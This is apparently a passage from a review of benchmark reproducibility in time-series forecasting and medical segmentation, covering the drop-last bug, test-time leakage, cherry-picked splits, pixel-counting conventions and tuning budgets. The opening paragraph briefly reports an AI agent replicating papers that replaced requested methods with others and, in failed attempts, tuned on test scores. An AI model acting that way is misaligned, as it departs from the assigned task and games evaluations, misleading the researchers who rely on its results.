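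The agent did worse with TFB than with an empty folder, mostly because it replaced the requested methods with others. Shen and colleagues also removed parts of TSFLab one at a time. Without the written guide, only three of 12 attempts passed, and every rejected attempt had used the wrong split boundaries on ETTh1. This mistake is easy to make because the file has 17,420 rows, but the standard protocol uses only the first 14,400 and tests on rows 11,521 to 14,400. An agent that splits the whole file 6:2:2 tests on rows 13,937 to 17,420, only 464 of which are in the correct test period. Without the common training program, five of 12 attempts passed. The agent's mistakes in the failed attempts included tuning on test scores and averaging the errors of separate batches.

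### What a match or a miss can establish

Agreement within 10% is reasonable evidence that a method works roughly as described, but it cannot confirm a gain of 2%. In a hypothetical example, a paper reports an MSE of 0.400 for a new model and 0.408 for the best baseline, and a replicator gets 0.430 for the new model. The replicated score is within 7.5% of the published one and counts as a match, but it is about 5% worse than the published baseline. Even if the replicated score matched exactly, the baseline's score would still be unchecked. Testing such a small gain requires re-running both models together, as later sections describe.

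A replicator can also match a published score too easily. If the paper omits the learning rate, the replicator can keep trying values until the scores agree. This is why the reviewers' check for settings chosen using test results matters.

When a reproduction fails, the fault may lie with the paper, the code or the replicator. The TSFLab experiment gives unusually clear evidence about the replicator, because it used the same papers in all four settings. With TSFLab, 27% of the results fell outside the 10% band, compared with 54% in the best of the other settings. Better tools and instructions could therefore have prevented about half of the misses in that setting, so the papers were not to blame for them. This estimate is rough because it rests on four papers and three attempts at each. Shen and colleagues were also testing their own system, which contains notes on the pitfalls of ETTh1.

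Replications by people support the same conclusion. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that a researcher named Raff tried to re-implement 255 machine learning papers without looking at any official code. Raff counted a paper as replicated if at least 75% of its claims held up, and 63.5% of the papers met that standard. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped, so some of the failures were probably due to poor communication. Clear writing, with implementation details and informative pseudocode, was the best predictor of success.

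Replications can also fail simply because time runs out. The replicators in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) spent up to 40 working hours on each study. They finished all the experiments in only three studies and ran out of time on 12. Missing code was the second most common reason for not finishing, even where the original researchers had released some of their code. The replicators had much more success when both code and data were available, although their sample was small.

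Even official code can give a lower number than the paper reports. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes reach a top score by averaging predictions from several networks, or over several altered copies of each test image, but barely mention this in the paper and leave it out of the released code. Someone who runs that code may wrongly conclude from the lower number that the method doesn't work.

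### Recomputing the GIFT-Eval leaderboard

It is much easier to recompute a table from saved results. GIFT-Eval is a public benchmark and leaderboard for forecasting models, including models pre-trained on large collections of series. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, a review first released in July 2026, print the scores of eight models from it. The benchmark measures each model's quantile loss, an error for forecasts that give a range of likely values. For every task, Chen and Wang divide this loss ℓ by the loss of a seasonal naive forecast, ℓ₀, and then take the geometric mean over all 97 tasks:

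$$R = \left(\prod_{d=1}^{97}\frac{\ell_d}{\ell_{0,d}}\right)^{1/97}$$

The seasonal naive forecast scores 1, and lower scores are better. The pre-trained model Chronos-2 scored 0.485. The best neural baseline in the table scored 0.816, and Auto-ARIMA, a classical statistical method, scored 0.912.

Leaderboards change as people submit new results, so Chen and Wang checked their table against a fixed version of the benchmark's repository, dated 6 July 2026. Their script reproduced all eight scores to three decimal places "without fitting the models". This confirms that they copied and averaged the saved results correctly, and because the version is fixed, others can check the same table later.

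Recomputing the averages from saved results is a weaker test than running the models again, because it repeats any mistake made before the results were saved. Chen and Wang are careful about this. The repository does not record the exact version of each pre-trained model used, or every detail of how its developers ran it. The developers of the three pre-trained models in the table report that no test data leaked into training, but recomputing the averages cannot verify this.

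When a statistical model exceeded the benchmark's time limit, the protocol was to use the seasonal naive result instead, and the saved files do not mark where this happened. Suppose it happened to Auto-ARIMA on 30 of the 97 tasks. Each of those tasks would contribute a ratio of exactly 1, so an overall score of 0.912 would mean a score of 0.912 raised to the power 97/67, or about 0.875, on the tasks the method finished. The substitution could therefore make the baseline look worse than it is, but it alone could hardly explain the lead of the pre-trained models, because 0.875 is still far from 0.485. Some neural baselines may also have supplied only a single forecast instead of a range, which is a disadvantage under quantile loss. Measuring the effect of these choices would require running the baselines again.

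The errors that recomputing can catch depend on what researchers have saved. Chen and Wang started from one score per task, so they could not have found a mistake in the code that produced those scores. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that researchers submit their models' predictions along with the scoring code, so that reviewers can calculate the metric themselves. In a trial with five reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest researcher could still forge the predictions, but the check would catch honest mistakes.

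### Medical segmentation

Comparable replications are scarce in medical segmentation, and no published study seems to have used AI agents to reproduce a group of segmentation papers, as Shen and colleagues did for forecasting. The closest equivalent by people is *Challenge Results Are Not Reproducible* (2023), in which Reinke, Grab and Maier-Hein re-implemented all seven methods from one task in a 2019 challenge. The task was to outline surgical instruments in images from 30 operations. The organisers had required each team to describe its method in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

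The descriptions were insufficient, and Reinke and colleagues could not even identify one team's basic network architecture. Most teams clearly stated simple choices, such as the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights), but many gave too little detail about how they altered training images or picked the final model. Where two readings of a description seemed equally likely, Reinke and colleagues trained both versions and kept the one with the better validation score.

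The winner changed in both of the challenge's rankings. One ranking measured robustness by the 5% quantile of the Dice score, which about 95% of the test images exceed. The original winner's score on this measure fell from 0.31 to 0.04, while the second-placed team's rose from 0.26 to 0.28 and put it first. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.40 between the original and replicated robustness rankings and 0.59 between the accuracy rankings. The original accuracy ranking had barely changed when Reinke and colleagues resampled the test images, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the new order. They mainly blame the poor documentation, though randomness in training may also explain some of the change. The study covers only one challenge.

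A replicator can narrow down the cause of a mismatch by running the official code as well as a new version. Odendaal and Bajic (2026), in *MNet++*, did this for MNet, a network that combines two- and three-dimensional processing of scans. These are the Dice scores, in percent, for the prostate in MRI scans and for the liver and liver tumours in CT scans:

| Model and source of the score | Prostate | Liver | Liver tumour |
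| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nnU-Net, as published in the MNet paper | 89.5 | 94.1 | 62.0 |
| MNet, as published | 89.8 | 94.3 | 66.3 |
| MNet, official code re-run | 89.1 | 94.4 | 52.1 |
| MNet, re-implemented | 89.0 | 94.3 | 54.6 |

The re-run and the re-implementation agree closely on the prostate and the liver, so the new code is probably faithful to the original. On tumours, both score more than 11 points below the published result, probably because Odendaal and Bajic trained for 150 passes instead of 500 and used only 50 of the 131 liver scans for training.

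Odendaal and Bajic had decided beforehand to accept a difference of two to three points, and they count the replication as a success based on the prostate and liver results. But MNet's published lead over nnU-Net on the prostate was only 0.3 points, about a tenth of the accepted margin. Both new prostate scores are below nnU-Net's published 89.5. Given the shorter training, this does not refute the lead, but it does not support it either. They took nnU-Net's scores from the MNet paper, so their study cannot determine which network is better.

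Reproduced scores match published ones much more closely when researchers release the trained network. In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) downloaded MedCLIPSeg, a model that outlines a lesion using an image and a short caption. They reproduced its published Dice scores on all seven test sets to within 0.02 points. For a second model, RecLMIS, they got 85.21, compared with the published 85.22. They set a wider tolerance of 1.5 points for their plan to retrain MedCLIPSeg from scratch.

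Even these closely reproduced scores were not a fair measure of performance. In the colonoscopy datasets, a program had written part of each caption using the correct outline of the polyp. For example, the program described a polyp as "small" if the outline covered less than 8% of the image. The model therefore received information about the answer at test time that no doctor would have in practice. Nataraj and colleagues built an alternative that estimates the size from the image alone. It scored 74.59 across five colonoscopy test sets, while the published model scored 77.23 with its captions.

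## Changing only the test data or the scoring code

A published score can change even when the model does not, because it also depends on which test examples the code counts. The best documented case in forecasting is the drop-last bug, which comes from one setting in the code that Zhou and colleagues released with Informer.

### The drop-last bug

Testing code feeds windows to the model in batches, because a graphics card can process many at once. If the number of windows is not a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is incomplete. PyTorch, the library that most of these projects use, has an option called drop_last to discard that incomplete batch.

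During training this does little harm. The code shuffles the windows before every pass, so a window that misses one pass will probably be in the next. During testing the windows stay in chronological order, so the option always removes the latest ones. The Informer code switched the option on for testing, and researchers who built their own models on that code kept the setting. *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark paper that helped expose the bug, found it in the code of FEDformer (an earlier Transformer forecaster) and PatchTST, among others. *PSformer* (2024) adds PDF and Time-LLM to the list.

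The ETTh2 dataset has a test period of 2,880 hours. At a horizon of 336, the first forecast covers hours 1 to 336 and the last covers hours 2,545 to 2,880, so there are 2,545 windows. The look-back window doesn't reduce this number, because the first forecasts can take their input from the validation period. With a batch size of 32, the code fills 79 batches and discards the remaining 17 windows. With a batch size of 512, it fills only four and discards 497, about a fifth of the test windows.

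Qiu and colleagues scored three models on ETTh2 with the option switched on. The second column here gives the number of windows discarded at a horizon of 336, and the others give the forecast errors:

| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
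| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

Assuming that only the test batch size changed, the errors fit a horizon of 336 and none of the other usual horizons. At a horizon of 720 there would be 2,161 windows, and batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512 would all discard the same 113 windows, so the last three rows would be identical. At 96 or 192, the last two rows would be identical.

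FEDformer has the lowest error when every window counts, and PatchTST has the lowest at a batch size of 512. The order already flips at a batch size of 64, which discards less than 2% of the windows. The reason is that the end of the test period is much harder to forecast than the rest. PatchTST's average error on the last 497 windows follows from the first and last rows:

$$\frac{2545\times 0.4203-2048\times 0.3483}{497}\approx 0.72$$

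The same calculation gives 0.57 for FEDformer. On the other 2,048 windows, PatchTST scores 0.348 and FEDformer 0.374. So PatchTST was better for most of the test period, and the bug removed the end, where FEDformer was better. The 497 windows start within a span of three weeks, so even with the correct test, one difficult stretch of data decides which model wins. It is hard to call either model better on this evidence.

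The bug also means that changing the batch size can lower the error without improving any forecast. A larger batch can discard more test data, though it doesn't always, as the 720-step case shows.

### Before and after the fix

Lin and colleagues published results for SparseTSF from before and after they fixed the bug. Lin and colleagues trained with a batch size of 256 on the two hourly ETT datasets. If they also tested with 256, the old code would have discarded the numbers of windows in the last column:

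| Horizon | ETTh1 before | ETTh1 after | ETTh2 before | ETTh2 after | Windows discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96 | 0.359 | 0.362 | 0.267 | 0.294 | 225 of 2,785 |
| 192 | 0.397 | 0.403 | 0.314 | 0.339 | 129 of 2,689 |
| 336 | 0.404 | 0.434 | 0.312 | 0.359 | 241 of 2,545 |
| 720 | 0.417 | 0.426 | 0.370 | 0.383 | 113 of 2,161 |

On both datasets, the MSE rose most at a horizon of 336, where the old code would have discarded the largest share of the test data. The 15% rise on ETTh2 at that horizon is far larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.004. The fix had less effect on the larger datasets, raising the MSE by at most 0.005 on Electricity and 0.010 on Traffic.

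SparseTSF lost its first place on ETTh2, as described earlier. On ETTh1 it stayed ahead at all four horizons, but its lead over the best baseline at 336 steps shrank from 0.018 to 0.002. Some of that change may be due to the baselines, whose scores in the two tables come from different runs. After the fix, DLinear's ETTh2 error fell from 0.338 to 0.282 at 96 steps but rose from 0.436 to 0.588 at 720 steps. The bug alone probably doesn't explain both changes, so SparseTSF's own scores are a better measure of the bug's effect.

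In September 2026, more than two years after Qiu and colleagues described the bug, Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the test code in the 16 repositories of their audit:

| What the test code does by default | Models |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps every window | DLinear, FITS, SparseTSF, CycleNet, TQNet, TimeBase, PhaseFormer, SegRNN, SOFTS |
| Has drop_last on, but tests one window at a time and so loses none | S-Mamba |
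| Discards the last incomplete batch | RLinear, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN, xPatch |

RLinear's repository dates from 2023, before anyone reported the bug. Amplifier's developers last changed their repository in March 2026. The shared library TSLib keeps every window, so a researcher who takes one model from TSLib and another from its own repository may score them on different windows.

xPatch's developers keep the bug on purpose. They want their default results to match the published baselines, and they point readers to separate results without it. There is some sense in this, since a model scored on every window would look unfairly bad next to baselines that skipped the hardest ones. But two papers with the same bug have only run the same test if they also used the same batch size, and few readers would think to check. Ait Yahia and colleagues advise comparing only results from after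 the fix.

Re-running only some baselines can leave corrected and uncorrected scores in the same table. *PSformer* reports corrected re-runs of PDF and PatchTST, but for Time-LLM it gives the scores from the original paper and warns that the bug may affect them. It also prints the corrected setting as True, which is the faulty value, presumably by mistake. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) switches the option off in all its experiments, which is enough as long as the code then averages over windows. If it averages over batches, the last batch in the ETTh2 example, with 17 windows, gets the same weight as each full batch of 32.

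In the same paper, the researchers tested whether it matters which part of the training data a model sees. They trained NLinear, a close relative of DLinear, on a tenth of the Weather training data, taken from four different places in the series. The average MSE was between 0.221 and 0.223 for all four. Weather is a different dataset from ETTh2, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but moving a boundary in the data doesn't always change the score much.

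### Learning from values that do not exist yet

Some forecasting systems use test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model, or a small correction layer called an adapter, as the true values come in after deployment. Because the scoring code has the whole test file in memory, it can also mistakenly pass in values that a real forecaster would not have yet.

Suppose a model forecasts the next 24 hours at midnight. The true value for each hour is known once that hour has passed, so all 24 are known only at the following midnight. Faulty code may update the model with all 24 true values at 1 am. The model's next forecast then covers 23 of the hours it has just learned from.

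Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini measured the effect of this practice in *Training on the Future* (October 2026). They trace it to test set-ups derived from FSNet, a 2023 method for online forecasting, and note that several groups had already begun to correct it. When a model makes a forecast at step s, their test program withholds the true values from training until step s + d. Setting d = 1 lets the model learn from future values. Setting d to the forecast horizon H releases the values as soon as all of them would be known, and a larger d simulates a slow data pipeline.

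They measured the leak's effect on simple adapters, including one that corrects each forecast using a running average of recent errors. On ETTh2, with a linear forecasting model, this adapter's error was 83% higher with the correct delay than with the leak. The MSE was 1.289 without an adapter and 1.424 with the adapter and the correct delay, which implies about 0.78 with the leak. A leaky test would therefore have shown the adapter reducing error by about 40%, when it actually increased error by 10%. With a PatchTST model, removing the leak raised the adapter's error by 110%. On ETTm1, the leak changed the error of two better adapters by only 6 to 8%, but it changed the error of another, which quickly discounted older data, by 76%.

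Fentazi and colleagues then tested four published methods, TAFAS, COSA, PETSA and DynaTTA, with the honest delay. They ran the released code with small patches that enforce the delay, and trained the underlying PatchTST model with the recipe from one of the methods' repositories. (Their own recipe gave 25 times the error on Electricity, so they drew no conclusions about the published methods from it.) Each forecast covered 24 steps. They used 25% of each series for training, 5% for validation and 70% for testing, so the errors are not comparable with those in the usual tables:

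| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 1.5238 | 1.3728 | 0.6552 | 4.7550 | 0.4134 |
| TAFAS | 1.4025 | 1.3864 | 0.6557 | 4.8071 | 0.4115 |
| COSA | 1.0239 | 1.7343 | 0.6480 | 5.5247 | 0.4121 |
| PETSA | 1.5016 | 1.4410 | 0.7868 | 6.6216 | 0.4603 |
| DynaTTA | 0.6168 | 1.4875 | 0.6965 | 5.4564 | not run |

The gains are real on ETTm1, where DynaTTA cut the error by 60%, COSA by 33% and TAFAS by 8%. PETSA cut it by 1.5%, but this was statistically significant for only one of three trained models. On the other four datasets, the largest significant gain was TAFAS's 0.5% on Traffic, which became a loss when the true values arrived one horizon later. On Electricity, all four methods made the forecasts significantly worse, PETSA by 39%. Fentazi and colleagues tested significance by resampling whole blocks of consecutive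 time steps, which allows for the similarity between neighbouring forecasts.

These results suggest that adaptation often adds little when a test respects the delay, at least for one underlying model and one short horizon. They don't show that the four methods owed their published gains to a leak, because Fentazi and colleagues measured the leak only on the simple adapters, and COSA's developers had already tested their method without one. Doubling the delay even lowered COSA's error on ETTm1 from 1.02 to 0.90, because it switched off the updates that COSA makes from partly observed windows, and those updates seem to have been doing harm.

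The comparison included the audit team's own method, a set of simple linear filters that correct the forecasts. It beat three of the four published methods on ETTm1, but the team reports that it made the ETTh2 forecasts significantly worse at longer delays. An existing linear corrector, which the team re-implemented, did better than the team's filters on ETTm1, with an error of 0.562.

### Choosing the test scans and the organs

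In medical segmentation, researchers often choose which patients to test on. BTCV, the abdominal dataset mentioned earlier, has 30 CT scans with public labels, but the challenge organisers kept the labels of the official test scans private. Anyone who wants a score without submitting to the challenge platform, Synapse, has to split the 30 public scans into training and test sets. Many papers also call the dataset Synapse.

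An especially common split of the scans comes from TransUNet, a 2021 network that combines a U-Net with a Transformer. It randomly assigns 18 scans to training and 12 to testing. TransUNet was also scored on only eight of the 13 labelled structures, and many later papers copied both choices. The eight are the liver, spleen, stomach, pancreas, gallbladder, aorta and the two kidneys. The other five are the oesophagus, the inferior vena cava, the portal and splenic veins (which share one label) and the two adrenal glands. Most of these five are thin or small, so their Dice scores tend to be lower.

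Leaving them out raises the average. If a model scores 0.85 on average for the eight organs and 0.70 for the other five (invented numbers), its average over all 13 is

$$\frac{8\times 0.85+5\times 0.70}{13}\approx 0.79$$

A "Synapse" score of 0.85 and a "BTCV" score of 0.79 could therefore come from the same predictions on the same scans. Leaving out five organs can also hide a drop in performance. If a new model gains 0.01 on each of the eight organs and loses 0.02 on each of the other five, its eight-organ average rises by 0.01 but its average over all 13 falls slightly. Following an established list does at least prevent each team from picking the organs that suit its model.

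With 12 test scans and eight organs, the final score is an average of 96 numbers. If a model completely misses one patient's gallbladder and a rival scores 0.80 on it, the model's average falls by 0.80 / 96, or about 0.008, relative to the rival's. That is as large as many reported gains, and having so few patients also adds statistical noise.

A custom split gives researchers another way to select favorable results. There are more than 86 million ways to choose 12 test scans out of 30. Suppose a new model is no better than the baseline, and the difference between their scores varies from split to split with a standard deviation of 0.01. A researcher who tries five splits and reports the best can expect a gain of nearly 0.012. This selection can happen unintentionally when a researcher tries another split because the first result looks disappointing.

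A shared split like TransUNet's is useful because it removes that freedom, but it becomes less reliable as more papers use it. The split has 18 training scans, 12 test scans and no validation set, so a researcher who wants to choose a learning rate or decide when to stop training must either set aside some of the training scans or look at the test scans. After many papers, even honest researchers will tend to build on designs that happened to suit those 12 patients. Five-fold cross-validation over all 30 scans would reduce the dependence on one small group, but it would take five times as much training.

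### Which pixels count

Even with an official split, researchers may not all run the same test. DRIVE, the most popular dataset for tracing blood vessels in photographs of the retina, has 20 images for training and 20 for testing. Papers on it usually rank methods by accuracy, the share of pixels the method labels correctly. They also report sensitivity, the share of vessel pixels the method finds, and specificity, the share of background pixels it leaves unmarked.

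A retinal photograph is a bright disc on a black rectangle. The black area makes up about 30% of the pixels, and any program can correctly label it as containing no vessels. Some researchers score only the disc, called the field of view, and others score the whole rectangle. Most papers don't specify which.

The choice makes a large difference. Take an image of 300,000 pixels, of which 210,000 lie in the disc and 30,000 of those are vessel. A method finds 24,000 vessel pixels and wrongly marks 4,500 background pixels, all in the disc. These are its scores:

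| Score | Disc only | Whole rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Specificity | 0.975 | 0.983 |
| Accuracy | 0.950 | 0.965 |

If researchers had scored this method on the whole rectangle, it would rank above a better method with an accuracy of 0.955 on the disc.

Kovács and Fazekas found a way to work out which pixels a paper had counted without access to its code or predictions, and applied it to 100 papers in *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021). It relies on the fact that the three scores constrain each other. With p vessel pixels and n background pixels, accuracy is a weighted average of the other two:

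$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{p\cdot\text{sensitivity}+n\cdot\text{specificity}}{p+n}$$

The number of vessel pixels is known from the reference labels, so one can solve for n:

$$n=p\cdot\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}-\text{accuracy}}=30{,}000\times\frac{0.950-0.800}{0.975-0.950}=180{,}000$$

The disc in the example has exactly 180,000 background pixels, and the rectangle has 270,000. If a paper reports 0.800, 0.975 and 0.950, those scores must come from the disc.

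Reported scores are rounded, so the test checks whether any whole numbers of correctly labelled vessel and background pixels could produce all of them, allowing for the rounding. Many papers also report only averages over the 20 images. For that case, Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, use a linear programming solver to search for image-by-image counts that would give the published averages. If none exist, it follows with certainty that either the scores or the assumed test conditions are wrong. Passing the test does not prove that the scores are right, since a wrong score can still be numerically possible.

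Fazekas and Kovács report that about 30% of the scores in the 100 papers on retinal vessels fitted neither the disc nor the whole rectangle, while the rest fitted only one of them. Most of the papers ranked methods by scores that were not comparable. Because papers copy results without labelling the region counted, a method could move up a table simply because its inventors had included the black border.

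Kovács and Fazekas then converted the whole-rectangle scores to disc scores and made a new ranking. In the example, the conversion subtracts the 90,000 easy border pixels from the correct ones:

$$\frac{0.965\times 300{,}000-90{,}000}{210{,}000}=0.950$$

The scores that fit neither assumption are harder to interpret. Some could be typing errors, and others may come from a scoring rule that nobody described.

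The same kind of check works on other medical problems. Fazekas and Kovács applied it to the ten most cited papers from a survey of skin lesion classification. Three did not give the information the check needs, two had no inconsistencies and three had a handful, possibly from typing errors. The other two reported scores that, under the usual definitions, could not come from the test they described, and later papers had copied those scores into their own comparisons. One of these two had used an unusual weighted average, which made sensitivity equal to accuracy and caused the inconsistency.

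The check can also reveal a leak. For a dataset of 300 recordings, 38 of them from premature births, one paper reported an accuracy of 0.9447 in five-fold cross-validation, with a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733. None of the 918 possible ways to distribute the two classes over five folds could produce these scores. Fazekas and Kovács found that the scores were possible if the test folds also contained the artificial copies of premature cases that the paper had used to balance the classes. Such copies closely resemble real training cases, so they make a test far too easy. An earlier team had reached the same diagnosis by re-implementing 11 papers, which took much more work.

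Fazekas and Kovács released their tests as free software. According to *mlscorecheck* (2023), the package includes ready-made tests for seven public datasets of retinal images. It is less useful for organ segmentation, because papers there mostly report Dice averaged over patients, and the test for averaged scores covers only accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the mean of the last two. Dice has one advantage over accuracy because it ignores correctly labelled background, so in the retinal example it is 2 × 24,000 / (30,000 + 28,500), or about 0.82, whether or not the black border counts.

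## Changing only the tuning: look-back windows and hyperparameter budgets

A baseline's score also depends on its settings. DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, has few settings, yet its published errors on the Weather dataset at a horizon of 96 steps range from 0.168 to 0.198.

### DLinear on the Weather dataset

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced DLinear in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* and reported an MSE of 0.176 on this test. DLinear splits the look-back window into a moving average and a remainder, applies one linear map to each, and adds the results. Zeng and colleagues gave DLinear a window of 336 steps and the competing Transformers 96. According to an appendix, they chose these lengths to suit each group, because the linear models underfit when the input is short and the Transformers tend to overfit when it is long.

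*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), the paper that introduced PatchTST, copied the 0.176, but a different number later became common. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) list the DLinear scores from several later papers. Under uniform settings, three of these papers report 0.196 and one reports 0.195. They point to the 2023 TimesNet paper, which set the window to 96 steps for every model to make the comparison fair.

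Both numbers still appear in recent papers. *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports 0.176, and *IndexNet* (2025), which presents a newer forecaster, reports 0.196.

Brigato and colleagues also trained DLinear themselves. They got 0.198 with uniform settings and 0.168, which is 15% lower, after a 40-trial search that tried look-back windows between 96 and 512 steps. The search also varied the learning rate, so the window may not account for all of the improvement.

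A new model's gain over DLinear depends on which DLinear score it is compared with. IndexNet scores 0.155 on this test, which is 21% better than 0.196, 12% better than 0.176 and 8% better than 0.168. But tuning only the baseline would be unfair to the new model, which might also improve. In IndexNet's table, iTransformer leads DLinear by 11% at the 96-step horizon and by 2.8% averaged over all four horizons. When Brigato and colleagues tuned both models, the average lead was 2.3%. So the 96-step horizon alone overstates the problem for this pair.

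The original comparison gave DLinear a longer look-back window than the Transformers, which explains about half of its margin over FEDformer on this test. With the longer window, DLinear's error was 0.176, 19% lower than FEDformer's 0.217 with 96 steps. When DLinear also used 96 steps, its error was 0.196, still 10% lower than FEDformer's.

PatchTST's developers tested the same suspicion by re-running FEDformer, Autoformer (another early Transformer forecaster) and Informer with six windows from 24 to 720 steps and keeping the best result. On ETTm1 at a horizon of 96, this cut FEDformer's error from the copied 0.379 to 0.326. But trying more windows doesn't guarantee a strong baseline. On Weather, FEDformer's best re-run score was 0.238, worse than the copied 0.217. The six windows included 96 steps, the length used for the copied score, so something other than the window must have made the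 re-run worse.

### Why the same window for everyone can be unfair

The benchmarks offer much more than 96 steps of history, and users choose the look-back window along with the model. Giving every model 96 steps ensures that they all receive the same information, but it may not be a fair comparison.

A 96-step look-back window suits DLinear poorly on Weather. The dataset has a reading every ten minutes, so 96 steps cover 16 hours, and a full day takes 144. The temperature at 3 pm today helps predict the temperature at 3 pm tomorrow. With a 96-step horizon, a 96-step window includes the reading from exactly one day earlier for only the last 48 forecast steps. A 336-step window includes the readings from one and two days earlier for every forecast step. FEDformer and Autoformer also receive time stamps, so a short window is probably less of a disadvantage for them.

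Hourly traffic has a weekly rhythm of 168 steps, which a 96-step window also misses. Ait Yahia and colleagues collected errors by window length for SparseTSF and for CycleNet, a small model that learns a repeating cycle for each series. These are averages over the four usual horizons:

| Model | Dataset | 96 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CycleNet | ETTh1 | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.430 |
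| CycleNet | ETTm1 | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| CycleNet | Weather | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.238 |
| CycleNet | Electricity | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| CycleNet | Traffic | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.406 |
| SparseTSF | ETTh1 | 0.428 | 0.404 | 0.394 |
| SparseTSF | Electricity | 0.222 | 0.171 | 0.163 |
| SparseTSF | Traffic | 0.635 | 0.429 | 0.405 |

On Traffic, the longest window cuts CycleNet's error by 16% and SparseTSF's by 36%. Changing only the window moves CycleNet's error by 0.080, whereas the best and worst of six quite different models were only 0.032 apart when PhaseFormer's developers ran them all on Traffic with 720 steps.

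The gap between the two models also seems to close with a longer look-back window. CycleNet is ahead by 0.149 at 96 steps, but the two are only 0.001 apart at 720. Ait Yahia and colleagues advise against comparing the two models because SparseTSF's scores date from before the drop-last fix. Still, that fix changed SparseTSF's published Traffic errors by at most 0.010, so it is unlikely to explain the gap at 96 steps. The models' designs are a better explanation. With 96 hours of input, SparseTSF forecasts each hour of the day from four past values, none from the same weekday a week earlier. CycleNet stores its cycle in the model's parameters, so it doesn't have to infer it from the window.

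A longer window isn't always better. CycleNet does best on ETTh1 with 336 steps. *FAiT* (2026), which presents a new Transformer, reports that iTransformer and PatchTST also improve on ETTh1 up to a moderate length and get noticeably worse at 512. Any fixed length therefore suits some models and datasets better than others.

Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* that researchers should tune the look-back window for each task. They tuned it (96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 steps) together with the other settings, running 20 trials for each combination of model, dataset and horizon. On Weather, Crossformer (a Transformer that reads all the series jointly) clearly beat TimeMixer with a 96-step window but lost to it with a 336-step window.

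Abdelmalak and colleagues found more broadly that models like PatchTST, which forecast each series separately, tend to gain most from long windows, so fixing the window at 96 steps favours models that combine information across series. With tuned windows, the separate version of PatchTST had the best average rank of the ten model variants tested on seven standard datasets. But on six simulated physical and biological systems whose variables strongly affect each other, the joint versions of Crossformer and TimeMixer took every first place. A few runs on Electricity and Traffic exceeded the available memory, so the researchers copied tuned scores for those from the TimeMixer paper.

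They also describe a plainly unequal comparison in which IRPA's developers tried windows of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for their own model but kept every baseline at 96.

### What an equal budget can mean

Most researchers would agree that a new model and its baselines should get equal tuning. They can mean at least five things by it:

| What is equal | What can still differ |
| --- | --- |
| The settings | How well those settings suit each model |
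| The number of trials | Computing time, and how much of the search space the trials cover |
| The computing time | The number of trials, which is smaller for slow models |
| The search space | Whether it contains good values for each model |
| The human effort | Skill and familiarity with each method |

Identical settings are the easiest to arrange, but DLinear shows their drawback. The main table in *TimeMixer* (2024) uses the same input length, batch size and number of training passes for every model, and an appendix gives results after a full hyperparameter search. TimeMixer's developers note that its lead over PatchTST shrinks after the search, but that it runs much faster. By Brigato and colleagues' count, TimeMixer had the lowest MSE in 94% of comparisons with identical settings and in 81% with searched ones.

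Sometimes only part of the set-up is equal. *AverageTime* uses a 96-step window throughout, but it varies the learning rate, batch size and dropout (how often training randomly switches off parts of the network) by dataset and horizon for its own model, while copying the baseline scores. The paper itself notes that results in this field are highly sensitive to hyperparameters.

Giving every model the same number of tuning trials is easy to report, but it may favour simpler models, which have fewer settings to tune. *MixBench-TS* (2026), a recent forecasting benchmark, gives every model 20 trials for each dataset and horizon. For DLinear, those trials cover four settings: the window, the learning rate, the batch size, and whether each series gets its own linear layer. TSMixer, a small neural network, has seven settings, so 20 trials explore them far less thoroughly. Using the same search space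 for both models wouldn't help much, because DLinear has no hidden layers to resize.

Equal computing time favours fast models more strongly. If one model trains in six minutes and another in an hour, ten hours allow 100 trials of the first and ten of the second. A single model also gets fewer trials with long windows, because it trains more slowly on them. *TSPP* (2023), a benchmarking tool for forecasting, warns that a search with a fixed computing budget may miss the best configuration for a long window.

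Human effort is probably the most unequal of the five and the hardest to measure. People tuning by hand make different decisions, and nobody can count the ideas a developer tried over six months of building a model.

### How the best score depends on the number of trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) worked out in *Show Your Work* what a given number of trials should buy. They assume random search, in which every trial draws its settings independently. Let X be the validation error of one such trial. The best of n errors is at least x only if all n of them are, which has probability P(X ≥ x)ⁿ. The expected best error is therefore

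$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n]=\sum_{x} x\left(P(X\ge x)^n-P(X>x)^n\right)$$

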